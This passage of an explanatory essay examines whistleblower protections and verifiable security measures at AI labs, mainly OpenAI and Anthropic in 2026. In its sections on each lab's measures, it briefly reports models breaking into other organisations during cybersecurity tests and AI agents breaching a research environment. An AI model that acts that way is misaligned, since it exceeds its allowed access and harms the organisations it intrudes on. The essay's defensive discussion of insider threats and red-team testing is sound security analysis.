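Federal law could weaken these protections. Wiblin describes a draft bill from Anthropic that would stop states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans. If Congress passed that draft, employees might no longer have a California safety framework to hold their lab to. Wiblin opposes the bill, and Anthropic has said it will rewrite the language on state laws.

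#### The federal bill

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. It addresses state theft most directly, because it defines an "AI security vulnerability" as a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire AI technology by theft or other means. An employee would not have to show that the lapse was illegal or that anyone had exploited it. The definition probably also covers the theft of methods, which SB 53 largely misses.

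The bill would protect contractors as well as employees, and stop labs from using employment contracts to waive its protections. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it was slow to decide, go to court. She could win her job back and twice her lost pay. The bill would not protect her if she took her concerns to a journalist or an outside safety group.

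A bill that has not passed both chambers before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 must be introduced again, and employees cannot rely on it until it becomes law. Existing federal trade-secret law gives narrower protection to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not by itself stop their employer from dismissing them.

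#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to have adequate cybersecurity for their most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure those models run on. Since August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive has covered people who report breaches of the act. An employee may report to the authorities without first telling her employer, and if her employer then penalises her, it has to prove that it had justified reasons.

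A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for. But the protection works through the employment laws of EU countries, so it may be little help to an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco, even if the AI Office accepts her report.

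### The labs' own reporting rules

An employee depends on her lab's policies until she loses her job, which is usually when legal protection matters. SB 53 requires large labs to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report dangers or violations internally. The lab has to share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It also has to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, so she should at least know that somebody read her warning.

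OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline, which improved on the situation earlier that year. In July 2024, senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same practices itself. They also asked whether its employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity (Senator Schatz's office's *Letter to OpenAI*).

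In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to provide a way to take some reports to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. Because the policy includes security standards, an engineer could use this process to report weak protection of model weights. Google's code of conduct forbids retaliation against workers who report possible violations of the law or company policy, but it was not written specifically for AI security.

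These policies are promises by the employer, which usually decides in a dispute whether it has kept them. OpenAI's anti-retaliation policy was already public when the company dismissed the three researchers, and OpenAI says it followed its principles. To judge the policy, an employee needs to know who investigates a complaint against a senior executive and whether that person can overturn a dismissal.

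An anonymous report may still identify its author if only four people know about the flaw it describes. According to Transformer's account of the Washington Post's reporting, the law firm that investigated Altman's removal gave employees no way to share information confidentially. A hotline run by an outside firm would help if the firm could describe the problem to the board without passing on the employee's exact words.

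The labs also differ in how clearly they tell staff what they may discuss with outside assessors. When Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR's staff employee-like access, it told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. Under a rule like that, Balesni would have known to keep the details of OpenAI's designs out of his proposal, and Korbak would have known what he could tell METR.

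## Security measures that staff can check for themselves

Employees can see whether their company follows a written rule about what they may tell METR. A general assurance is much harder for them to check. OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann, for example, told Reuters, in an article carried by NDTV, that protecting the company's technology, data and people is "a responsibility we take seriously". That may well be true, but a careless company would have given the same answer, because it is easy to give and outsiders can't disprove it.

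Suppose an employee thinks her leaders are equally likely to be careful, meaning they would delay a release for the sake of security, or careless. Almost all leaders of both kinds claim to take security seriously, so hearing the claim should leave her estimate at 50%. Moving engineers from products to security is better evidence because it delays the products. If 80% of careful leaders and 20% of careless ones would do it in a quiet month, then after seeing it she should put the chance that hers are careful at:

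(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

She learns less from the same step after a public attack, because customers and regulators then push careless leaders to take it too. If 95% of careful leaders and 70% of careless ones would move the engineers at that point, her estimate that her leaders are careful should rise only to about 58%. The percentages are invented, but they show why a modest step before an attack can deserve more credit than a large one after it.

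### What OpenAI did in 2026

In August, Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security, according to a single Reuters source. This may be OpenAI's most expensive security measure. TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* describes what sounds like the same initiative, but in its account OpenAI only asked a quarter of its developers to set aside "some time" to find and fix weaknesses.

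If a quarter of the engineers came to 100 people, moving them for three months would take about 1,300 weeks of work away from products, while borrowing each of them for two days would take 40. The engineers and the managers who lost them know which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI has published more detail about a recent security sprint, which may be the same effort. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, the company called an internal "code red", and more than 250 people used its models to look for vulnerabilities in over 100 service areas. The work took precedence over everything except critical business operations. AI agents wrote the fixes, and OpenAI had to roll back 0.53% of them.

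OpenAI staff closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but the company's figures don't include how long those issues had been open. The company reacted impressively fast if the models had found the flaws that morning. If some came from OpenAI's backlog of older findings, though, engineers had left flaws open that they could have fixed in a day.

OpenAI admitted that its follow-up checks found a gap between the fixes that engineers had merged into the code and those running on its machines. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the page, cautions that recording a finding as complete does not prove that anyone independently verified the repair. OpenAI also used the original page to invite other organisations to apply for its cybersecurity models, so the sprint also served as advertising and is slightly weaker evidence of sacrifice.

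Greg Brockman's post *The Defender's Window* (out by 18 August 2026, the date of Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*) describes four lines of work at OpenAI. The company's models check code changes before release, sort almost all initial security alerts before a person sees them, and search its systems for ways in. The company is also investing in basics such as isolating networks and giving each account as little access as possible. An engineer can see whether a model reviewed her last change, but only the security team would know how many real attacks the alert-sorting misses. Brockman gave no targets or results for any of this work.

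OpenAI announced its next sprint, with Cathedral, on 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment on employees' complaints. OpenAI had probably been negotiating with Cathedral before Reuters called, so the timing doesn't show that the sprint is a publicity exercise. Staff still shouldn't treat the timing as evidence of their leaders' commitment to security. Outsiders who attack a system are more likely than its builders to find embarrassing flaws, but staff don't yet know which systems Cathedral will be allowed to attack or who will see what it finds.

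OpenAI raised its rewards for outside researchers at the same time. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The top payout of $172,000 depends on bonuses, because the highest base reward is still the $100,000 that OpenAI set in March 2025. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product earns up to $30,000.

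Paying researchers the maximum for 100 exceptional security findings would cost OpenAI $17.2 million, so the scheme is cheap compared with delaying a model. It is still easy for staff to check, because researchers will complain publicly if OpenAI doesn't pay, but it won't catch a dishonest employee.

Labs are also recruiting from US intelligence agencies, reportedly including the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). These recruits probably know more than most engineers about how states recruit spies. Staff will learn more about their leaders from whether one of these recruits can delay a launch than from the hiring itself.

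### What Anthropic did in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, in early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training for security and safeguards, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for ten weeks, the effort took 1,500 engineer-weeks from product work.

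Anthropic made this move about three months before it discovered that its models had broken into other organisations, so it is better evidence of leaders' priorities than anything OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. Still, press reports in March about Anthropic's unsecured documents may also have prompted the move, which the company attributes to the growing abilities of its Mythos models. Anthropic also published its account a month after disclosing the break-ins, when it had good reason to mention earlier precautions. Employees who changed jobs in April can confirm the dates.

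Some of the results directly concern theft. Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access (access they always have, without requesting it) to systems containing model weights or customer data. It didn't say how large the cut was, so 1,000 accounts could have become 900 or 30. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder to send a stolen model out.

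The effort apparently did less for Anthropic's office systems, which Cathedral still got into after most teams had met their exit criteria.

Anthropic acknowledged that the effort also missed tests of its models, especially those run by outside firms. The earliest break-in by a model happened in April, as the effort was starting. It went undetected for about three months, according to a congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and might not have found the break-ins without that disclosure. But it told the public within a week of starting the review.

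Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It also paused, for several weeks, training in the riskier environments, or practice tasks, in which those models learn by trial and reward, though most of that training has resumed. The pauses probably delayed new models, which is a sacrifice. But they were meant to stop models from misbehaving, so the cut in standing access should matter more to an employee worried about spies.

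| Step | What came before it | What it cost | Who can confirm it | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moves production engineers, August | Hugging Face attack and Hacktron's break-in | Product work | The engineers and their managers | How many moved, and for how long |
| Brockman's measures, August | Hugging Face attack | Unstated | Engineers, for code checks; the security team, for the rest | Targets and results |
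| OpenAI plans a sprint with Cathedral, November | Questions from Reuters | Unstated | Cathedral and the staff who take part | Which systems it covers, and who sees the findings |
| OpenAI raises bug rewards, November | Questions from Reuters | Up to $172,000 per finding | Outside researchers | How fast OpenAI fixes what they find |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers, April | New Mythos models; press reports of unsecured documents | Most new features for weeks | The engineers and their managers | The exit criteria, and how many people can still reach the weights |
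| Anthropic pauses tests and some training, summer | Break-ins by its models | Several weeks of some training | Research staff | How much it delayed new models |

### Promises about insiders and states

Leaders can also commit in advance by publishing what they will protect and against whom. Anthropic made a fairly specific promise of this kind, then narrowed it on 14 May 2025 by removing sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covered. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

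Anthropic may have concluded that no lab could yet stop such people, in which case correcting the standard openly was more honest than claiming to meet it. But it could have made the correction months earlier. Because the correction came the week before the launch, staff could not tell whether the company had made it for security reasons or to meet the release date. Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope nine months later, in the February 2026 risk report that Delaney and colleagues quote.

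An employee needs a promise most when it is hard to keep, because leaders would do the easy things anyway. A lab might make ten security promises, three of which turn out to require delaying a launch. If it keeps the other seven and rewrites those three a week before they apply, it can truthfully say that it has never broken a promise, even though anyone who relied on one to delay a launch was let down.

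Anthropic rewrote its whole policy in February 2026. TIME reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new policy relies more on published goals and regular reports. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models among the company's priorities. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, and the August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

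A goal is weaker than a pledge, but regular reports let staff compare what the company said in its last report with what it did. Anthropic moved its engineers and paused new features less than two months after dropping the pledge. Its leaders were evidently willing to accept some delay without a rule requiring it, so staff shouldn't judge them by the policy alone.

OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities, which Delaney and colleagues also quote, requires safeguards that are robust to malicious actors "either internal or external". That covers insiders in principle, but an engineer can't tell from it whether OpenAI means a resentful colleague acting alone or one backed by a foreign intelligence service, who is far harder to defend against. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is easier to interpret because it recommends protection in line with RAND's levels, with higher levels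 for more capable models. Google can still decide otherwise, since this is only a recommendation.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to protect against insider threats and describe their security measures to the EU's AI Office. Employees don't normally see those descriptions. Under California's SB 53, large labs must publish and explain any significant change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, but they can still weaken a framework and then comply with the weaker version.

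It would help more if labs committed to giving six months' notice before weakening a security standard. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to announce its change by November 2024 for it to apply to Claude Opus 4. Otherwise, the company would have had to delay the model or admit that it was releasing the model below its own standard. Staff would have learned something about their leaders from whichever option they chose.

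### Figures that staff could follow

A lab could tell its employees how many people can reach the weights. The count should include access to retired models that are still highly capable, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. It would be better to count everyone who could copy the weights within a day without a second person's approval, because a lab could otherwise report that only ten people have standing access when another 300 can get it in five minutes by filling in a form.

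A lab that reported its median time to fix serious flaws would address the former OpenAI researcher's complaint that known flaws stayed open for months. But the median can be badly misleading if it covers only the flaws that the lab has fixed. Suppose a lab finds 11 serious flaws, fixes five of them in two, three, four, five and six days, and leaves the other six open for more than 90 days. The median is four days for the fixed flaws but more than 90 days for all 11. A lab should therefore include open flaws and give the age of the oldest. It should also count a flaw as fixed only when the fix is running everywhere, given the gap that OpenAI found.

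The useful figure for warnings is the share that received a decision and a reason within, say, 30 days. An automatic thank-you message shouldn't count. The lab should publish the number of warnings next to the share, because leaders could otherwise raise the share by discouraging people from sending warnings. An employee can partly check the figure by seeing whether her own warning got an answer.

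Security teams already learn a lot from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues recommend that some of these tests begin with a dishonest insider who has help from a foreign intelligence service. Once the lab has fixed the weaknesses a test found, it could tell staff how far the testers got and how long they went unnoticed. Some tests would cost almost nothing. For example, a lab could hide a dummy recorder in a conference room and count the days until somebody found it.

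An outside assessment against RAND's security levels would cover what employees cannot see, but it is hard to arrange. Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among AI security priorities, and specifications for the most demanding red-team tests second in value for money. If the field still needs to write these protocols and specifications, two competent assessors could place the same lab on different levels.

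RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the authors' commercial interests had influenced these recommendations. A lab that hired its own assessor would have a similar conflict of interest, since it could choose a lenient one. The board could choose the assessor instead, and tell staff the security level, the date and which systems the assessment covered.

No frontier lab appears to publish any of these five figures. OpenAI has released a good deal about its sprint but no median time to fix, and Anthropic has said that it reduced access to the weights but not by how much. Either company may share more with its staff.

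### Gaming and secrecy

Leaders who know that staff are watching a figure may improve the figure without improving security. A manager might reclassify a serious flaw as moderate to protect the median. Counts can also mislead without any dishonesty. Anthropic found that its own reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which let flawed environments stay in use too long. Anyone looking only at the number of open warnings would have underestimated the problem.

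Random checks are a fairly cheap answer to this. If 10% of the flaws that a lab has marked as fixed are still exploitable, an outsider who retests 30 of them at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

The objection about secrecy is stronger, since details of access rules and monitoring would help a malicious employee. Sharing them only with staff doesn't solve the problem, because a lab with thousands of employees should assume that anything it tells all of them may reach a foreign state.

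The risk varies a lot between figures, though. Knowing that fewer than 50 people have access to the weights is little help to a spy who wants to recruit one of them, because he still needs a name. The median time to fix serious flaws is more sensitive, since an attacker who knows that they last for two months can plan around that. A lab could instead tell staff what share of flaws it had fixed within its target time, without revealing the target. Red-team results are mostly safe to share once the lab has fixed the weaknesses they describe.

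Some information will remain too dangerous to circulate. A few employees whom their colleagues trust, from outside the security team, could read the full figures in confidence and tell everyone else whether the summary was fair. They would become attractive targets for spies, so the lab would have to keep the group small and protect it.

OpenAI has already published dozens of details about its sprint, so labs can't plausibly argue that every figure helps attackers. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* advises other organisations to measure whether deployed fixes are closing their vulnerabilities faster. OpenAI could start by sharing its own measurement of this with its staff.
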